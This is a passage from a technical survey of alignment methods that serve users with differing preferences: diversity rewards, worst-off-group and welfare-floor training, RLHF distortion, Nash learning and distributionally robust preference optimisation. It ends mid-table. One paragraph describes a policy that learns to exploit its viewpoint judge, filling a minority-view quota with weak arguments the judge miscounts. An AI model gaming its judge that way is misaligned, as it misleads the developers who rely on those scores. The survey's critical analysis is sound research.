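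### Diversity rewards and data selection

Other methods encourage variety without specifying how much the policy should have. DivPO (*Diverse Preference Optimization*) runs DPO on pairs chosen from several responses to each prompt, with a rare, high-quality response as the preferred one and a common, low-quality response as the rejected one. DARLING multiplies the reward for each response's quality by a measure of how much it differs from other responses to the same prompt.

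MODA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), adds a diversity bonus. The model answers each prompt six times, with the instructions "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A response gets the bonus only if its quality score passes a threshold for that prompt, set somewhat above the score of the worst of five responses from the starting model. The bonus is the response's distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five, so one outlier can't raise the bonuses of the rest.

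The paper compared the methods on Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning. In the table, diversity is the average distance between responses on four tasks in creative writing and scientific ideas, and accuracy is the average on seven general benchmarks.

| Method | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| starting model | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING | 0.312 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MODA | 0.419 | 73.2% |

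MODA leads in diversity partly because it was trained on a distance measure similar to the one used to score diversity. When measured with a separate classifier of whether responses differ in meaning, diversity rose much less, from 0.427 to 0.482. On one task, proposing new research papers, MODA was barely more varied than the starting model. With extended reasoning, diversity rose far more, but quality on NoveltyBench, a creative-writing test, dropped from 4.90 to 3.39.

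The threshold mattered. When the reward was instead a weighted sum of quality and diversity, a diversity weight of 1 had little effect, while weights of 10 and 100 increased variety but lowered accuracy when the model answered in its numbered roles. Rewarding diversity alone made accuracy in those roles collapse.

### Choosing the target, the prompts and the judge

Each method implies a choice about the right spread of answers, even if the developer never considers it. SPL at α = 1 aims to match the raters' split, so the people hired to compare responses stand in for all the model's users. MARA and maximum entropy treat all good responses alike, so a fringe view gets as much weight as a popular one if both score well. A viewpoint target makes the choice explicit and separates it from the reward, but someone still has to choose the target, and Dierking and colleagues leave open how. A target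 can also include choices that are easy to miss. The one in their experiment gave no weight to the midpoint, which discouraged answers that set out both sides fairly, even though many users might prefer them to a model that takes a random side.

Variety is also unwelcome on many prompts. A question about Einstein's birthday has one right answer, so a model that varies its answers will sometimes be wrong. SPL applies the same α to every prompt, including these. Pan and colleagues limit the entropy term to correct outputs, which works only where a program can check them. With MODA, developers can decide when they use the model, because omitting the role instruction gives ordinary single answers. Stance-distribution matching relies on its relevance judge, whose mistakes could train the model to dispute a settled fact in a fixed share of its answers.

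Errors in the judge's viewpoint labels directly distort the mix of answers. Suppose the target is 80/20 and the judge mislabels 10% of responses on each side. If training matches the target exactly according to the judge, only 12.5% of responses actually express the minority view, because some mislabelled majority responses count towards its 20%. With an even target, symmetrical errors cancel out, but one-sided errors do not. If the judge labels a fifth of the arguments for a proposal as arguments against it, training to a 50/50 target produces a true split of 62.5% for and 37.5% against.

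A developer can estimate a judge's random errors by having people label a sample. A more serious problem is that a policy trained against the judge can learn to exploit it, as with any reward model. The policy could fill the minority view's quota with weak arguments that the judge counts as that view but that nobody who holds it would recognise as their own.

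## Choosing one model for groups of users who disagree

A viewpoint target fixes how often a model takes each side, but it doesn't measure how satisfied users are with the answers. Other methods estimate how much each group of users values each response. The developer then needs a rule for weighing one group's gains against another's losses.

### Three rules for one disagreement

Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and a prompt has three possible responses. The majority likes A best, the minority likes B best, and both groups like C fairly well.

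| Response | Value to majority | Value to minority | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With no KL penalty, the policy with the best average always gives A, and the minority gets nothing. The policy that does best for the worst-off group always gives C. A third option is to maximise the average while guaranteeing the minority a minimum. If that minimum is 0.35, the best policy gives A and C half the time each. The majority then gets 0.85, the minority 0.35, and the average is 0.75.

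Giving B more often would also meet the floor, but it would lower the average by 0.6 for each unit of value the minority gains, compared with 0.14 for C. A floor above 0.7, however, can only be met by giving B some of the time. A floor of 0.85 requires an even mixture of B and C, which lowers the average to 0.45 and leaves the majority with 0.35, far less than the protected minority's 0.85.

The worst-off rule ignores group size. If the minority were only 1% of users, the rule would still choose C every time, and the average across users would fall from 0.99 to 0.70. The rule also doesn't guarantee diversity, since C is a single answer. The rule would mix A and B only if both groups valued C at less than 0.5.

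The worst-off rule also needs a common zero for the two groups' values, and comparisons can't provide one, just as they can't for safety scores. Adding 1 to all the minority's values would make the rule pick A, because both groups would appear to get 1 from it. The response with the best average would stay the same, because the shift adds 0.2 to every response's average.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to groups the developer has not identified in advance. The researchers first prove what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much feedback each group supplies. Let η be one group's share of the feedback, and let ε measure how far its preferences are from those of the others. With two groups,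 ε is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same outcome.

The theorem compares the policy trained on the single reward with the best policy for that group alone. The shortfall is at least a multiple of ε(1 − η), so it is larger for groups that are small or unusual. The exact rate is doubtful, because the proof sketch squares a reward gap that is itself bounded below by a multiple of ε(1 − η). Squaring would give the smaller quantity ε²(1 − η)², but the shortfall would still be larger for small or unusual groups.

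"Impossibility" is a strong word for the result that no single policy can match every group's own favourite. Even policy C leaves each group 0.3 short of its favourite. Separate reward models don't remove the conflict, but they let a developer see which group is losing out.

#### Finding the groups

The method sorts users by a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the groups and fitting the models:

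1. Start with a chosen number of reward models.
2. Assign each user to the model that best predicts all of that user's choices together.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons from its own users.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

For example, one model might give a user's three choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another might give them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.34 and 0.06, so the user joins the first model's group. Nobody has to label the groups, but the developer must know which comparisons came from the same person and choose the number of groups.

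The algorithm then trains the policy in rounds. In each round, it estimates how well the current policy serves each group, picks the worst-served one, and takes a PPO step to increase that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

#### Results

In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case because neither group cared about the quality that the other wanted, so a short, positive review satisfied both.

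A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating users who had different preferences. The 60 training users were split equally between two groups, and the algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a single reward model with groups of unequal size. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, the model correctly predicted the larger group's choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

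The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups. Each cell gives the larger group's win rate, then the smaller group's. The ratios are the relative sizes of the groups in the single reward model's training data.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
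| single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
| single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10:1 models. But its reward models were trained on equally sized groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, and there the gains were 8, 2 and 3 points. The larger group's win rate was at most about one point lower than with any of the single-reward models.

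The evaluation used 50 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 7 percentage points for each win rate. So few of the individual differences are convincing, although the smaller group did better under MaxMin-RLHF in every comparison. The experiment also does not show whether the sorting step would work when the minority includes only a few users.

### Group robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, assume that the groups are known and write each user's group into the prompt. (The method is unrelated to GRPO.) This label lets one model give A to the majority and B to the minority, so that both get a value of 1. The model may still learn some groups' preferences less well than others, either because those groups supplied fewer comparisons or because their choices are harder to predict.

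The method therefore minimises the largest DPO loss of any group:

minimise over π: max over g of L_g(π)

Here L_g is the DPO loss on group g's comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues show that applying the worst-off rule later, when choosing a policy for rewards that are already known, would change nothing. When prompts are labelled by group, each group has its own best answers, and improving one group's answers doesn't make another's worse.

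#### How the weights change during training

Every group has a weight α_g, and the weights sum to 1. If N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from group g, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random comparison from the whole dataset and note its group g and its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply α_g by exp(η_α ℓ N/N_g), where η_α is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
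3. Update the policy on that comparison, with its gradient multiplied by α_g N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing small groups less often. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and two groups' losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5. On average, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by a factor of e^0.04 per step. If the weights start equal, the first group has 88% of the total after 50 steps. If the extra training brings the first group's loss down to the second's, the weights stop shifting.

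The theory guarantees that the worst group's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. The guarantee applies to the average of the parameters across all steps, and only when the loss is convex, such as when a developer trains just the final layer. The main language-model experiment updated all layers, so the guarantee does not cover it.

#### Tests on simulated groups and national surveys

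In simulations with two groups, the method had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and a simpler correction that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction gave much of the improvement. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, the simpler correction had no effect, while the method's adaptive weights still helped.

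The language-model test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with IPO's squared loss instead of DPO's. Averaged over five runs, adaptive weighting lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the country with the worst results, and narrowed the gap between countries. Most of the weight went to the second and fifth groups, on which the model had done worst before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so a shortage of comparisons can't explain the model's poor results there.

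For each question, training treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. A view held by 49% of a country's respondents could therefore appear in training only as a rejected response. The method made the model fairer between countries, but it could still suppress minority views within each country.

Ramesh and colleagues propose softening the worst-off rule by giving the worst group's loss a weight of χ and the average loss a weight of 1 − χ. Applied to the values of A, B and C without a KL penalty, this mixture always picks A when χ is below 0.125 and always C when χ is above it. Like other fixed weightings, it can't reliably produce the half-and-half policy that a floor of 0.35 selects.

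### A welfare floor with a statistical guarantee

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies the third rule. An "oracle" is a source of preferences, such as a group of users, and "offline" means that training uses a fixed set of comparisons. Two sources, the target population and a protected group, judge the same N pairs of responses. Fitting a reward to each source's choices gives r₁ for the population and r₂ for the protected group. The policy then maximises the average r₁, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average r₂ at or above a welfare floor. As in the one-shot method for safety floors, the algorithm only searches for the Lagrange multiplier λ.

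The new element allows for errors in the fitted rewards. Let ε₂ be the largest error in r₂ that is consistent with the data at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. After T steps of searching for λ, the protected group's true welfare falls below the floor by at most ε₂ plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. Only more data reduces ε₂, and halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

A more cautious version raises the floor by ε₂ before training, so that the true welfare meets the original floor at the chosen confidence level. If ε₂ = 0.05 in the example with A, B and C, the floor rises from 0.35 to 0.40. The policy gives C 57% of the time, and the average falls from 0.75 to 0.743. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets the higher floor, it stops and reports this.

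Latham and Moharrami state that the guarantee covers only average welfare over a fixed distribution of prompts. It does not extend to any particular prompt or response, or to a different distribution. A policy could serve the protected group well on everyday questions and badly on the few that matter most to it. The constraint can also be called a protection for a group only if the preferences come from people identified as its members and there is a good reason for the chosen threshold.

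The threshold is also meaningful only if the reward scale has a fixed zero point, unless the developer sets the threshold as a margin over the reference policy, as the one-shot method does. The proofs assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the algorithm can compute averages exactly, which is unrealistic for free-form text.

Their main experiment uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, to maximise safety subject to a floor on helpfulness. It doesn't involve user groups, and the policy only chooses between two existing responses to each prompt. On about 7,000 test examples, the average helpfulness score was −0.629, above the floor of −0.647. Both numbers come from the fitted reward model, so the result shows that the search for λ works but doesn't show that any group was better off.

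The fitted reward parameters also had a norm of about 116. At that size, the main error bound contains a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰, so it guarantees nothing useful for this experiment.

### When RLHF misses the best average

Ordinary RLHF can fall far short of maximising average satisfaction, even though this may seem the easiest of the three aims. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how far short it can fall, using a model in which each user has their own utilities u between 0 and 1. A user prefers response x to response y with probability σ(κ[u(x) − u(y)]), where κ measures how consistently people choose. If users pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6. The paper calls this constant β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

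A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 10 means that, in the worst case, another policy could give users ten times the average utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable, because a choice reveals little about how strongly a user feels. Suppose κ = 4.6 and about 19% of users value one response, S, at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values S at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can tell S from the rest, although its average utility is 2.3 times as high. In general, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

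(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ))/(1 − e^(−κ))

which is about 2.34 at κ = 4.6. RLHF without a KL limit can do worse than this, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the same expression, or about 5.5.

#### How a KL budget makes it worse

With a KL budget, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ. The proof uses a population in which a tiny minority loves a response that everyone else dislikes. The table gives this example for κ = 10, where the minority is 10/(10 + e^10), or 0.045%, of users.

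| Response | Value to minority | Value to majority | Average utility | Wins against Z | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.035% | about 50% |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 | 0.050% | about 50% |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 | – | almost 0 |

Z stands for a large set of interchangeable responses, so almost every comparison involving X or Y is against Z. Both nearly always lose, but Y wins slightly more often because the minority's strong preference for Y adds more wins than the majority's mild preference for X. The reward model therefore scores Y about a third of a unit above X. X would beat Y 73% of the time in a direct comparison, but the data contain too few of these comparisons to change the scores.

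Without a KL limit, this mistake would be harmless, because RLHF would select Z, the best response. But suppose the limit is 1 nat and the reference policy almost never produces Z. Raising Z's probability to a useful level would then exceed the limit, whereas moving all the probability to either X or Y uses only 0.69 nats. RLHF and DPO both move it to Y, but the best policy within the limit puts it on X, which has 220 times the average utility of Y.

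The ratio of 220 requires extreme conditions. It assumes κ = 10, at which users with the strongest possible preference choose against it only once in 22,000 comparisons. Z's reference probability must also be extremely small, or the rest of the budget could raise Z's probability enough to matter. Even when the reference probability is e^(−1000), the ratio falls to about 130. At the more plausible κ = 4.6, the construction gives a ratio of only 2.2, although making the minority smaller could raise it to about 6.

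Most importantly, the comparisons mainly involve responses that the reference policy almost never produces. In ordinary RLHF, many of the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when all of them come from it. The mismatch is more likely when a developer reuses comparisons collected for another model. Gölz and colleagues also prove that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of κ.

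### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which avoids this failure by using win rates instead of a single reward. The method treats training as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy within the KL budget and tries to have its responses preferred to the other player's. The solution is a policy that no other policy within the budget beats more than half the time. In the example with X, Y and Z, this policy gives X nearly every time, because X beats Y in a direct comparison.

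Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the expression above, which is the lowest bound any method can guarantee with one comparison per user. At κ = 4.6, users' average utility is therefore at least 43% of the best average that the KL budget allows. The bound holds for any reference policy, any KL budget and any way of choosing which pairs to compare.

The proof is short. Let U_N be the average utility of the Nash policy and U* that of the best policy within the budget. Because no policy beats the Nash policy, it wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, with a slope of 1/4, and a straight line from zero to κ has a slope of s = (σ(κ) − ½)/κ. These two lines bound the win rate:

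½ ≤ win rate of the Nash policy ≤ ½ + κ(U_N/4 − s U*)

The term in brackets can't be negative, so U*/U_N is at most 1/(4s), which equals the expression above.

This guarantee covers only the average. With the values of A, B and C and κ = 4.6, A beats C in 65% of comparisons and beats B in 79%, so the Nash policy always returns A, and the minority still gets nothing. Gölz and colleagues describe a high average as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population. Their analysis also considers one prompt at a time, so it doesn't cover how well a network learns win rates from similar prompts.

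### Objections to protecting groups

#### Unknown or badly chosen groups

MaxMin-RLHF can find groups only if each user supplies several comparisons. Gölz and colleagues point out that users cannot be sorted into groups from a single comparison each. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that their method needs known groups, and suggest clustering or expert advice when the groups are unknown.

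These methods can only help a group if the developer's categories, or the clustering algorithm, separate it from the people who disagree with it. Suppose a developer sorts users by country, and each country contains the same 80/20 split over A, B and C. In every country, the average value is then 0.8 for A and 0.7 for C, so the worst-off rule picks A, and the minority in each country gets nothing.

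#### Small and noisy groups

The worst-off rule is sensitive to noise because it acts on whichever estimate is lowest. If ten groups all have a true value of 0.7 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.55 on average. Training would then favour a group that is no worse off than the rest.

Adaptive weighting can amplify such errors. A group that supplied 10 of 1,000 comparisons has a factor N/N_g of 100. With a step size of 0.01, a single comparison with a loss of 2 multiplies the group's weight by 7.4 before rescaling. The same comparison would multiply the weight of a group with half the data by 1.04. One careless answer from a small group can therefore redirect training for a while.

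A group's loss may also be high because its members disagree with one another, rather than because the model serves them badly. Suppose one group splits evenly on every comparison. Its DPO loss can't fall below log 2, or 0.69, which is also the loss of an untrained policy on every group. The untrained policy therefore minimises the worst group's loss, and learning what other groups want can't improve the objective. The survey experiment avoided this problem by counting only each country's most popular answer as correct. A more general remedy would be to compare each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, but this requires estimating that minimum for every group.

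#### Losses for the majority

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case methods often improve results for the worst-served group but worsen the average or the results for the best-served group. They also expect little benefit when groups are equally large and equally easy to learn. The majority's small losses in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments are encouraging, but both tests made it possible to satisfy everyone. A model could write a short positive review in the film-review test and use group labels in the survey test.

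Where groups want incompatible things and the prompt doesn't identify the user, how much the majority loses by accommodating the minority depends on the available compromises. Choosing C instead of A takes 0.3 from each majority user and gives 0.7 to each minority user. If both groups valued C at only 0.4, the worst-off rule would mix A and B equally, taking 0.5 from each majority user and giving 0.5 to each minority user. Because four times as many people would lose as gain, the average would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The developer can limit that loss with a floor by choosing how much to guarantee, but the comparisons don't determine how much the minority is owed.

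## Protecting against preferences and prompts unlike the training data

Group floors and worst-off rules protect people only if the developer knows the groups or can infer them, and only on the kinds of prompts in the data. Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't need group labels or a forecast of what will change. The developer decides how far future data may differ from the training data, and training optimises the model for the worst case within that distance.

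### A game against an adversary

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. Distributionally robust optimisation adds an adversary who can replace the data distribution P with another distribution Q, as long as Q stays close to P:

minimise over θ: max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example, D measures distance between distributions, and ρ is the radius. The distributions within the radius form the uncertainty set.

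Suppose 80% of comparisons have a loss of 0.2 and the other 20% have a loss of 1.0, so the average is 0.36. If D is the KL divergence KL(Q || P), a radius of 0.22 nats lets the adversary change the mix to 50/50, which raises the average to 0.60. Training then gives the harder comparisons half the weight. A model that lowered the loss on these to 0.6 but raised the loss on the others to 0.35 would do worse on the original mix (0.40 instead of 0.36) but better in the worst case (0.48 instead of 0.60).

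The choice of distance determines what the adversary can change. A KL set allows it only to reweight existing examples, so if every rater in the data prefers short answers, no distribution in the set contains someone who prefers long ones. Total variation distance is a simpler measure of reweighting: the share of probability that moves, which is 0.3 in this example. A Wasserstein set lets the adversary alter the examples themselves, with larger changes using up more of the allowed distance.

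#### What happens to a minority answer

Robust training can protect a minority without identifying its members. Suppose raters split 80/20 on every comparison. Ordinary DPO minimises its loss by predicting that 80% of raters prefer the majority answer. The minority's choices then have a higher loss, so an adversary that can shift the data distribution within a KL radius makes them more common. The robust solution is to predict the smallest majority that the radius allows, or an even split if the radius is large enough. The last column assumes that the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and that β = 0.1.

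| KL radius (nats) | Predicted majority | Minority answer's share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.0001% |
| 0.05 | 66.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 60.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.223 | 50% | 50% |

A radius of 0.05 has about the same effect as Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2. At a radius of 0.223, the model learns nothing from the comparisons and stays at the reference policy. If the population doesn't change, the model's average loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.50 for ordinary DPO. If the 20% were mistakes, training has discarded good information to guard against a population that doesn't exist.

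### Changed preferences

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a model whose users come from a different population than its raters. Their uncertainty sets contain distributions over whole comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response was preferred. They propose one method for a KL set and another for a Wasserstein set.

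#### KL DPO

For a KL set, the worst distribution is found by multiplying each comparison's probability by exp(ℓ/τ), where ℓ is its DPO loss, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Each training step therefore computes ℓ for every comparison in the batch, weights the comparisons by exp(ℓ/τ), and updates the policy on the weighted loss. A smaller temperature τ corresponds to a larger radius. In the worked case, τ = 0.58 produces the half-and-half mix.

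However, the developer fixes τ rather than the radius, and τ, like β, sets a penalty instead of a limit. If the gap between the two losses doubled from 0.8 to 1.6, the same τ would put 80% of the weight on the harder comparisons, and the radius would grow from 0.22 to 0.83 nats.

The right τ also depends on β. Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with β = 0.01, which keeps DPO losses close together. If the policy's log probability ratio favours the chosen response by 10 nats in one comparison and is neutral in another, their losses differ by only 0.05. At τ = 0.1, the neutral comparison gets 1.6 times the weight of the other because its loss is higher. At τ = 0.005, the smallest value in the experiments, it gets about 17,000 times the weight, so one or two comparisons can dominate a batch.

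#### Wasserstein DPO

The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between examples. Xu and colleagues use the version that averages squared distances. For small radii, the worst-case loss is approximately

average DPO loss + ρ √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ‖²)

where ∇_z ℓ measures how quickly the loss changes as the example z changes. Suppose half the examples have a slope of 2 and half have a slope of 0. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves only the steep half, by a distance of 0.14 each, and the average loss rises by 0.14. Penalising the slope leaves the adversary less to exploit.

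The implementation can't differentiate with respect to words, so it uses the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. It also drops the square root and penalises each example's squared slope, which gives an upper bound only when the average squared slope is above 1. The method in the theorem can change which response a user prefers, but the label has no slope, so the implemented penalty mainly discourages the loss from reacting sharply to small changes in the text's representation. This may still regularise training usefully, but it is a weak model of a population with different tastes.

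#### Guarantees and tests

For a simple class of policies, the proven bound on the error in the robust parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4) with n comparisons, while the bound for ordinary DPO shrinks like n^(−1/2). Halving the robust bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues don't know whether a better analysis would close the gap. The proof requires every distribution in the uncertainty set to cover the differences between responses well.

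In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned from preferences that gave 90% of the weight to expressing fear and 10% to expressing anger. As the evaluation gave more weight to anger, DPO's reward fell while the rewards of both robust methods stayed fairly stable. In the second, Llama models with 1 billion parameters learned from equal mixtures of two qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five qualities in the evaluation.

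The third experiment used a reward model to pick the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, then tested the trained models on six public benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on three of them, with τ = 0.005 for KL DPO.

| Model and method | Following instructions | Hard mathematics | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, DPO | 55% | 8% | 36% |
| 3 billion, KL DPO | 74% | 19% | 35% |
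| 3 billion, Wasserstein DPO | 62% | 6% | 36% |
| 8 billion, DPO | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| 8 billion, KL DPO | 72% | 24% | 34% |

KL DPO's gains are large, but the benchmarks mostly test whether answers are right, not whether new users like them. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training. An 8-billion-parameter model solves only 3% of the mathematics problems after DPO, so DPO may have damaged it, and KL DPO may only have done less damage. Wasserstein DPO needs a second gradient computation at each step, and Xu and colleagues lacked the computing power to run it on the largest model.

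### Changed prompts

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) mainly address prompts unlike those in training. They make both stages of RLHF robust, using total variation distance. They train the reward model to minimise its worst-case loss over reweighted comparisons, then train the policy to maximise its worst-case penalised reward over reweighted prompts. They also apply the idea to DPO.

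In each stage, the adversary works on one batch at a time. It raises the average loss as much as possible by moving weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of 16 comparisons with ρ = 0.2, the three easiest lose all their weight, the fourth loses a fifth of its weight, and the hardest goes from 6% of the total to 26%. At ρ = 1, the hardest comparison gets all the weight, so a single mislabelled one can determine the whole update.

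The theory covers policy updates made with a robust version of natural policy gradient, an algorithm that adjusts each step to how strongly the policy's parameters affect its outputs. The experiments instead used PPO and multiplied each response's advantage by the adversary's weight for the prompt.

Reward scores have no fixed zero, which causes a problem for this step. One prompt can have lower scores than another even if the model answers both equally well. The adversary would then give the lower-scoring prompt more weight, as if the model had answered it worse.

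#### Results by radius

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. These are averages over five runs:

| Radius | All tasks | Reasoning | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3% | 66.8% | 45.0% |
| 0.1 | 72.7% | 68.9% | 44.3% |
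| 0.2 | 72.9% | 71.4% | 42.5% |
| 0.4 | 61.0% | 52.1% | 33.5% |
| 1.0 | 46.4% | 44.7% | 32.3% |

The best overall gain is 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, since the two averages have standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. The gain in reasoning is larger but comes with a loss on hard chat. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training had the best average, at 79.3% against 78.8% for the best robust version.

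Large radii also made training unreliable. One run at ρ = 1.0 scored 73.4%, while the average for that radius was 46.4%. The largest improvement that Mandal and colleagues highlight, 23.4 points on a set of mathematics problems, comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. The five-run average at that radius was well below that of ordinary training.

Robust PPO, trained on 5,000 examples, did best at ρ = 0.1. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on one unfamiliar dataset, HHH Alignment, and from 59.9% to 61.6% on another, MT-Bench. Other radii changed these results by at most about a point. Robust DPO improved more:

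| Radius | Data like the training set | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 0.2 | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 62.2% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 | 64.5% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Accuracy on familiar data rose by up to 3.6 points, which is odd because the method is supposed to give up some performance there to do better on unfamiliar data. Focusing on hard comparisons probably helped the model learn the original task better. This may also explain some of the gain on unfamiliar data, which would then have little to do with robustness.

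### Errors in the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) lets the adversary change the reward instead of the data. Its Wasserstein set contains distributions over reward functions, because each user may value responses differently. But a policy's expected reward depends only on the average of these functions, so in effect the adversary may change the fitted rewards r̂ for each prompt by a total of at most δ across all responses.

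This reduction means the method doesn't protect minorities. A response that half of users love and half hate counts the same as one that leaves everybody indifferent, if the averages match.

#### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

The obvious approach is to maximise the worst-case reward. The adversary does most harm by taking δ from the policy's most likely response, which leaves

E[r̂(y)] − δ max over y of π(y)

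Wang and colleagues minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is the difference between the reward of the best policy, chosen with knowledge of the true rewards, and the reward of the policy that the developer actually trained. Now the adversary does most harm by adding δ to a response that the policy rarely gives. The worst-case regret is

δ + max over y of [r̂(y) − δπ(y)] − E[r̂(y)]

The table shows the probabilities that each rule, with no KL penalty, assigns to three responses with fitted rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. Each cell lists the probabilities in that order.

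| δ | Best worst-case reward | Least worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.5 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 30%, 0% |
| 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 53%, 43%, 3% |

The first rule penalises the policy's largest probability, whichever response has it, so it ends up spreading probability evenly. At δ = 2 it gives the worst response a third of the probability. The regret rule gives a response probability only to the extent that an error in the rewards could plausibly make it the best. If the fitted rewards are right, the expected reward at δ = 2 is 0.60 under the first rule and 0.88 under the regret rule.

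Wang and colleagues proved that the regret rule always does at least as well as maximising the worst-case reward when the reward model ranks responses correctly, even if its scores are wrong. When the ranking is wrong, which is when over-optimisation is most serious, the regret rule can do worse. In the earlier four-response example, the reward model gives a rare bad response the score that belongs to a rare good one. Even with a budget of δ = 2, which is just large enough to include the true rewards, the regret rule gives the bad response 75% of the probability, and the true expected reward falls from 0.25 before training to 0.125. Maximising the worst-case reward gives all four responses equal probability and raises the true expected reward to 0.375.

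Unlike the χ² penalty, neither rule takes account of how much data supports each score.

#### The training step and its results

A real policy has too many possible responses to apply the regret rule exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore use GRPO with 16 sampled responses per prompt and add a bonus to each reward. They rescale the probabilities of the 16 responses to sum to 1. If π is a response's rescaled probability and τ is a temperature, the bonus is

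16 δ w π, with w proportional to (1/π) exp((r̂ − δπ)/τ)

and the weights w sum to 1. The bonus is larger for responses with high rewards and low probabilities. In the strongest version, δ also grows with the KL divergence from the starting model, because the reward model is likely to make larger errors on unfamiliar responses. There is no KL penalty.

The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a small proxy reward model and evaluated it with a larger gold model. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows the improvement over the starting model at the point where each method's gold reward peaked, averaged over five seeds.

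| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
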